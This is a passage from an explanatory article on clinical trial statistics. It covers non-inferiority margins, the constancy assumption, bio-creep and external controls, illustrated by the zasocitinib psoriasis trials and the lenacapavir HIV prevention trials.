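If the committee counted an optimistic AI forecast as evidence, the trial would stop even sooner, and any error in the forecast would affect the result. It is better to use the forecast to plan when the committee checks the data than to lower the threshold for stopping.

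Researchers also lose the long-term comparison, because patients on placebo usually switch to the drug. After regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines in December 2020, Pfizer and Moderna offered them to the people in their placebo groups, and most accepted. Refusing them during a pandemic would have been hard to justify. But within months almost nobody was left to compare with, and researchers had to use less reliable studies of the general population to estimate how quickly protection faded. The lost months matter even more in a slow disease such as lung scarring, because a benefit may fade or a delayed harm, like fialuridine's, may appear in that time. Stopping the lung trial at its halfway check would spare 42 patients at most six months each on placebo, which is a small gain when many thousands of people might then take the drug for years.

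## Testing a new drug against one that already works

When a placebo would expose patients to serious harm, researchers usually give the control group an existing drug that works. This protects the patients but makes the new drug's benefit much harder to detect, because two effective drugs tend to differ less from each other than from a placebo.

### The arithmetic of a good control group

Take a disease in which 30% of patients improve on placebo and 60% improve on the existing drug. The sample-size formula from the osteoporosis example becomes

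n per group = 10.51 × [p_N(1 − p_N) + p_C(1 − p_C)] / d²

Here p_N and p_C are the shares of patients who improve on the new drug and in the control group, and 10.51 is (z_α + z_β)² at 90% power. The gap d is how far the true difference between the drugs is from the difference the company has to rule out.

If the new drug also helps 60% of patients and the control group gets placebo, d is 30 percentage points and the trial needs about 53 patients per group. If the control group gets the existing drug, the two drugs work equally well, so the company can only show that its drug is not much worse. If it wants to rule out that its drug is 10 points worse, d is 10 points and the trial needs about 505 patients per group. If the new drug helps 65% and the company wants to show that it is better, d is 5 points and the trial needs about 1,965 patients per group.

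| Share of patients the new drug helps | Patients per group to beat placebo | To show it is less than 10 points worse than the existing drug | To beat the existing drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53 | 505 | impossible |
| 65% | 38 | 219 | 1,965 |
| 70% | 28 | 119 | 473 |
| 80% | 16 | 47 | 106 |

### Setting the margin

In a non-inferiority trial, the company decides in advance how much worse the new drug may be than the existing one. This margin is 10 points in the example. Researchers calculate the 95% range for the difference between the drugs, and the new one passes if the unfavourable end of that range is within the margin. With 505 patients per group, the range extends about 6 points either side of the measured difference, so the new drug passes if its measured result is less than about 4 points worse than the existing drug's.

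Such a trial has no placebo group, so it can show that the new drug works only with the help of older evidence:

new − placebo = (old − placebo) − (old − new)

The new trial measures the difference between the new drug and the old one. The estimate of the old drug's advantage over placebo comes from earlier trials. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) recommends pooling those trials and using the smallest effect in the 95% confidence interval, which it calls M1. If the interval runs from 20 to 40 points, M1 is 20. A new drug that is less than 20 points worse than the old one would then be better than placebo.

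But few doctors would want a drug that had lost nearly all of the old one's benefit, so the FDA usually expects a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss that would be clinically acceptable. For large heart trials, M2 is typically half of M1, and halving M1 gives the 10-point margin used here. For antibiotics, which tend to have large effects, M2 is commonly 10 to 15 points. Preserving much more than half of the benefit is often impractical. In this example, a 5-point margin would require about 2,018 patients per group.

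The FDA used this method for reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Pooled placebo trials showed that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 by a cautious estimate. The agency wanted reteplase to keep at least half of the cautious figure, so the company had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than on streptokinase. Its trial did so, and the FDA approved the drug.

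Passing a non-inferiority trial shows that a drug works, but not that it is as good as the old one. In a trial with 2,000 patients per group, if the new drug did 5 points worse than the old one, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 8 points worse. The new drug would pass because the whole interval falls within the 10-point margin, even though the trial had shown it to be inferior.

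A drug with fewer side effects might still be worth that loss. FDA accepts that a wider margin may be justified if the drug has been shown to have an important advantage. A European draft, EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), would not let companies widen the margin at the planning stage because of an advantage they only assume. Under the draft, companies should first show that the drug works and then demonstrate the advantage separately. The European approach seems safer, because any company could assume that its drug will have fewer side effects.

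### If the old drug's effect has shrunk

The calculation assumes that the old drug still works as well as it did in the placebo trials, which may be decades old. Regulators call this the constancy assumption. It can fail because patients, diagnoses or general care have changed. For example, in the trials that showed ACE inhibitors work in heart failure, patients took them along with diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors now also prescribe beta blockers and spironolactone, and FDA notes that nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still provide as much added benefit. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* describes treatments whose advantage over placebo has fallen over time.

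Suppose that in the example general care has improved so much that 55% of patients would now get better on placebo, while 60% still get better on the existing drug. The existing drug's advantage over placebo is then only 5 points, half the margin. A new drug no better than placebo would pass the trial about 36% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. The company might not notice that the advantage had shrunk, because the control group would still improve at the usual rate of 60%.

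Regulators have several safeguards against this. The FDA's test uses the cautious end of both ranges. This makes it stricter than a single calculation that pools old and new data, and leaves some room for a smaller effect. Keeping half of the benefit leaves more room. The EMA also expects companies to compare their patients, dropouts and control-group results with those of the old trials.

A margin can also be a ratio. Deaths on placebo had been falling in the streptokinase trials, so a fixed number of percentage points would have become too generous. For a later clot-dissolving drug, tenecteplase, the FDA used relative risk instead. The control drug, alteplase, cut deaths to at most 0.78 times the placebo rate, and keeping half of that benefit meant a rate of at most 0.89 times the placebo rate. Tenecteplase's death rate could therefore be at most 0.89 / 0.78 = 1.14 times that of alteplase.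 The trial ruled out a ratio above 1.10.

### How a careless trial makes two drugs look alike

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to tell an effective drug from an ineffective one. Lacking it mostly hurts the company in a placebo trial, where a working drug may look no better than placebo, but helps the company in a non-inferiority trial, where the aim is to find little difference between the new drug and the existing one. *Through the looking glass* points out that non-inferiority trials therefore have no internal check on assay sensitivity.

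In the most extreme case, the trial enrols patients whom neither drug can help, perhaps because many have the wrong diagnosis. If 30% of each group improve anyway, a useless drug passes about 93% of the time.

Smaller mistakes can also let an inferior drug pass. A drug that is exactly 10 points worse than the old one should pass only 2.5% of the time. But if 10% of the patients in each group end up taking the other group's drug, the measured difference shrinks to 8 points on average, and the drug passes about 9% of the time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports a similar figure of up to 8–10%. The usual practice of counting every patient in the group they were assigned to doesn't prevent this. That practice is cautious in a placebo trial because it makes the drug's benefit look smaller, but here it also makes the drug's inferiority look smaller.

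FDA warns that even careful non-inferiority trials may be uninformative in depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain, where proven drugs often fail to beat placebo.

The best way to show that a trial can detect a working drug is to give one group the new drug, another the old drug and a third placebo. If the old drug beats placebo, the trial has this ability, called assay sensitivity. EMA calls this three-group design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. Where a placebo group is impossible and assay sensitivity is doubtful, the company may have to show that its drug is better than the old one.

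### Drift towards placebo

A drug that passes a non-inferiority trial can become the control in the next one, so small losses can add up. In the example, a drug that helps 55% of patients instead of 60% has a 36% chance of passing. If it becomes the standard, a drug that helps 50% can pass against it, and then one that helps 45%. The last drug has only half of the original drug's benefit over placebo.

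If three drugs are tested in turn, each slightly worse than the one before, the chance that all three pass is about 5%. But if design models let ten companies each bring a slightly worse drug to trial at every step, three or four would pass each time, and doctors might adopt any of them.

*A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 paper on migraine, sees a real risk of "bio-creep" in migraine prevention, where several similar drugs compete. Bio-creep is the gradual loss of effectiveness that can occur when each new drug is tested against the last and allowed to be slightly worse. The paper recommends basing the non-inferiority margin at least partly on the control drug's original placebo trials, not just on its result in an earlier head-to-head trial. FDA also wants a control drug whose effect is well defined, most obviously from its own placebo trials, so a drug that had only passed a non-inferiority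 trial would be a poor choice. Comparing each new drug with the best available one would also stop the drift.

*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* examined registered and published trials and concluded that the margins chosen do not prevent a loss of benefit on average. It also warned that sponsors may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

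### Better than the Beatles

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues listed this as one reason new drugs keep getting more expensive, calling it the "better than the Beatles" problem. If the Beatles' records were free and nobody ever tired of them, a new song would have to be better than theirs to find an audience. Old drugs also keep working, and they become cheap once their patents expire.

The same thing happens with successive design models. Suppose an early model designs the first effective drug for the disease, which helps 60% of patients. Its maker needs a trial of 106 patients to show that it works better than a placebo. A later model then designs a drug that helps 65%. If giving a placebo is no longer ethical, the company needs 438 patients to show that the new drug is not much worse than the first, and 3,930 to show that it is better. If 1,000 patients a year join trials, the first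 drug's trial takes about six weeks to fill, and the trial to show that the second drug is better takes almost four years.

A company might reasonably settle for the 438-patient trial, but then neither doctors nor the model's developers would learn that the newer drug is better. Trials will therefore often fail to detect steady, modest progress from one model to the next.

The need for larger trials applies much less to drugs that are far better than the existing one. A drug that helps 80% of patients needs 106 patients per group to beat the existing drug. One that helps 90% needs only 39, fewer than the first drug needed against placebo. If AI leads to drugs that are far better than today's, companies can prove it with fairly small trials. Better existing drugs mainly make it harder to prove slight improvements, which have accounted for a lot of medical progress.

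### Zasocitinib against three controls

Takeda has tested zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill that Nimbus designed with physics simulations, against a placebo and two existing drugs. The two pivotal trials each compared it with a placebo and apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. Dermatology Times' *Phase 3 Results Signal a New Era for Oral Targeted Therapy* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks zasocitinib beat both on the two main measures, the share of patients with clear or almost clear skin and the share whose score on PASI, a standard severity scale, had improved by at least 75%.

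EMA prefers this three-group design. With a placebo group, nobody had to assume that apremilast still worked as it had in old trials. The comparison with apremilast showed that the new pill was better than at least one drug patients were already taking.

Apremilast was a fairly weak comparator, however. Deucravacitinib, the Bristol Myers Squibb pill sold as Sotyktu, had already outperformed it, so beating apremilast didn't show which of the two newer pills was better.

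Takeda therefore ran its head-to-head trial against deucravacitinib. ChemXplore's *Takeda's zasocitinib outperforms deucravacitinib in Phase 3 psoriasis head-to-head* reports that 606 people took either 30 milligrams of zasocitinib or 6 milligrams of deucravacitinib once a day, without knowing which. The main endpoint was completely clear skin after 16 weeks, a strict measure that left plenty of room for improvement.

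If the true rates are the 14% and 35% observed in the trial, about 83 patients per group would have given 90% power. Takeda could not know those rates in advance. Its 606 patients, split evenly, gave the trial 90% power to detect a gap as small as about 10 percentage points.

When a new drug clearly beats one that already works, the result doesn't depend on old placebo trials or on a margin, and it shows that the trial could detect a difference between the drugs. A company can still rig such a comparison by giving too little of the old drug, but this trial used Sotyktu's approved dose of 6 milligrams. The trial lasted 16 weeks, which is short for a disease that people treat for decades. It also gave zasocitinib to only about 300 people, so it had less than an even chance of revealing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 500.

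### Lenacapavir and a control group that never existed

HIV prevention already had a drug so effective that the usual trial designs no longer worked. Truvada, a daily pill that the FDA approved for prevention in 2012, lowers the risk of infection by more than 90% in people who take it as prescribed, according to *Comparing Approaches for Estimating Counterfactual HIV Incidence*. A placebo group would therefore have been unethical when Gilead Sciences wanted to test lenacapavir, an injection given every six months.

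A non-inferiority trial would have been very large. If Truvada cut infections from 2.4 to 0.24 per 100 people a year, researchers would need to see about 88 infections to rule out that lenacapavir allowed twice as many. That would take some 37,000 person-years of follow-up (one person followed for one year is a person-year). The constancy assumption was also doubtful, because Truvada's results in earlier trials with women had varied greatly, depending on how many of them took the pills.

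Researchers, regulators and companies had meanwhile agreed on another design, which compares the infection rate among people taking the new drug with an estimate of the rate without any preventive drug. The Forum for Collaborative Research's *Protocol Design Considerations* (2021) explains that the estimate was meant to replace comparisons with an existing drug, not placebo-controlled trials, which remained the gold standard.

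Gilead used this design in two trials, PURPOSE 1 and PURPOSE 2. Each also randomly assigned some participants to Truvada, and PURPOSE 1 tested a newer pill, Descovy, as well. Everyone got both injections and pills, some of them inactive, so nobody knew who was on which drug.

| | PURPOSE 1 | PURPOSE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | girls and women aged 16–25 in South Africa and Uganda | mostly men who have sex with men, in seven countries |
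| Estimated infections per 100 person-years without a preventive drug | 2.41 | 2.37 |
| Infections per 100 person-years on lenacapavir | 0 (none of 2,134 people) | 0.10 (2 of 2,179) |
| On Truvada | 1.69 (16 of 1,068) | 0.93 (9 of 1,086) |
| On Descovy | 2.02 (39 of 2,136) | not tested |

The estimate came from the people who volunteered for the trials. In PURPOSE 1, 8,094 of them had a usable HIV test, and 504 turned out to be infected already. A further blood test showed which infections were recent, because antibodies bind to the virus more strongly as the months pass. It classed 92 as recent. The basic formula is

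infection rate = R / (N × D)

R is the number of recent infections, N is the number of uninfected people and D is the average time an infection still looks recent. If D is about half a year, the rate is 92 / (7,590 × 0.5), or 2.4 per 100 person-years.

Some old infections also look recent, and Kelley, Matovu Kiweewa and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of the Counterfactual HIV Incidence in the PURPOSE Trials*, give a formula that corrects for them. Leaving out its adjustment for missing tests, it is

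infection rate = (R − βP) / [N × (D − βT)]

P is the number of infected people, β is the share of old infections that the test wrongly classes as recent, and T is the time after which an infection counts as old, here two years. If β were 1%, the estimate would fall only slightly, from 2.42 to 2.39.

Who volunteers affects the estimate more than the laboratory error does. People who have just tested negative are less likely to be infected, so the trials excluded anyone tested in the previous three months. People who know they have HIV may stay away, which would make the estimate too low. An underestimate is safer than an overestimate because it makes a new drug look less effective than it is.

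Kelley and colleagues, several of whom work for Gilead, compared the trials' estimates of background HIV incidence with figures from other methods, such as those based on infection rates in an earlier trial or on the link between rectal gonorrhoea and HIV. These figures ranged from 1.89 to 9.35 per 100 person-years, and most were higher than the trials' own estimates. *Background HIV Incidence in PURPOSE 1 and 2 PrEP Trials* (Parienti, 2025), a separate analysis from a French university hospital, modelled the infection rate among participants who took fewer than two preventive pills a week and so had almost no protection. The rate was 2.57 in PURPOSE 1, close to the trial's estimate of 2.41. In PURPOSE 2 it was 3.38, compared with an estimate of 2.37, but few people there took so little of the drug, and they may have been at unusually high risk. The analysis also had to assume how much protection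 each number of pills gives.

For lenacapavir, none of these differences matters much. At the estimated rate, about 47 people in its PURPOSE 1 group would have caught HIV, and none did. Luck would be a plausible explanation only if the true background rate were about a sixteenth of the estimate. Lenacapavir also beat Truvada in both trials, and that comparison was randomised, so it didn't depend on an estimated rate. Kelley and colleagues report that the US approved lenacapavir in June 2025. The European regulator's expert committee backed the drug in July, after a review that included the World Health Organization and eight national regulators, according to *Global regulatory collaboration for the assessment of lenacapavir*.

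Descovy's estimated effectiveness depends on which background rate is used. Its infection rate of 2.02 is 16% below the official estimate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An alternative estimate of 2.03 would mean that Descovy had almost no effect, while another of 4.77, the rate observed in an earlier trial, would mean that it prevented more than half of infections.

Descovy also shows how a non-inferiority trial can mislead. Its infection rate did not differ significantly from Truvada's, but neither pill clearly lowered infections below the background rate, because most of the women rarely took them. Anyone who saw only the comparison between the pills might have concluded that both worked.

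### When controls from outside a trial can be trusted

The background rate in the PURPOSE trials is an outside control, meaning that people were not randomly assigned to it. Old trial results, medical records and digital twins are also outside controls when they replace a placebo group. The comparison can mislead if the outside group differs from the treated patients in a way that affects the outcome.

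FDA sets three conditions for using such evidence to estimate an existing drug's benefit over no treatment. Researchers need a good estimate of how untreated patients fare, an estimate of how well the drug works (preferably from several settings), and comparable treated and untreated patients. The difference between the two groups must also be large. If 10–20% of patients recover without treatment and 70–80% recover with it, the drug's effect is clear. If the rates are 40% and 55%, a slightly different definition of the disease could explain the whole gap.

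Contraceptives easily meet the last condition. Kelley and colleagues point out that contraceptive trials already rely on a pregnancy rate from outside the trial, about 80 a year per 100 women without contraception, compared with one or two on an effective method. No plausible difference between the groups of women could explain such a large gap.

Lenacapavir was also well suited to comparison with a background infection rate. That rate came from the same clinics and pool of volunteers as the treated participants. Laboratory tests identified infections, so people's hopes for the drug could not affect the result, and the likely errors made the drug look less effective. However, the background rate was estimated for the months before people joined, and their risk may have changed during the trial.

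Control groups drawn from outside a trial are especially unreliable for lung scarring. In the FIBRONEER-IPF trial, the yearly loss of lung capacity on placebo differed by 43 millilitres between patients who also took nintedanib and those who took no other drug. That difference is more than half the loss prevented by nerandomilast, the drug being tested. An outside control group with the wrong mix of patients could therefore hide most of a real benefit or make a weak drug look strong. Rentosertib needs a randomised control group for this reason, unless its effect turns out to be several times larger than that of the existing drugs.

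Lenacapavir's success makes the next HIV prevention drug harder to test. If people taking lenacapavir have 0.1 infections per 100 person-years, a trial would need about 88,000 person-years to rule out that a new drug allows twice as many. Comparing the new drug with an estimated background infection rate avoids the need for such a large trial, but researchers can measure that rate only among people at high risk who use no preventive drug. As more people take lenacapavir, this group will shrink and may become less like the people who join the trial.
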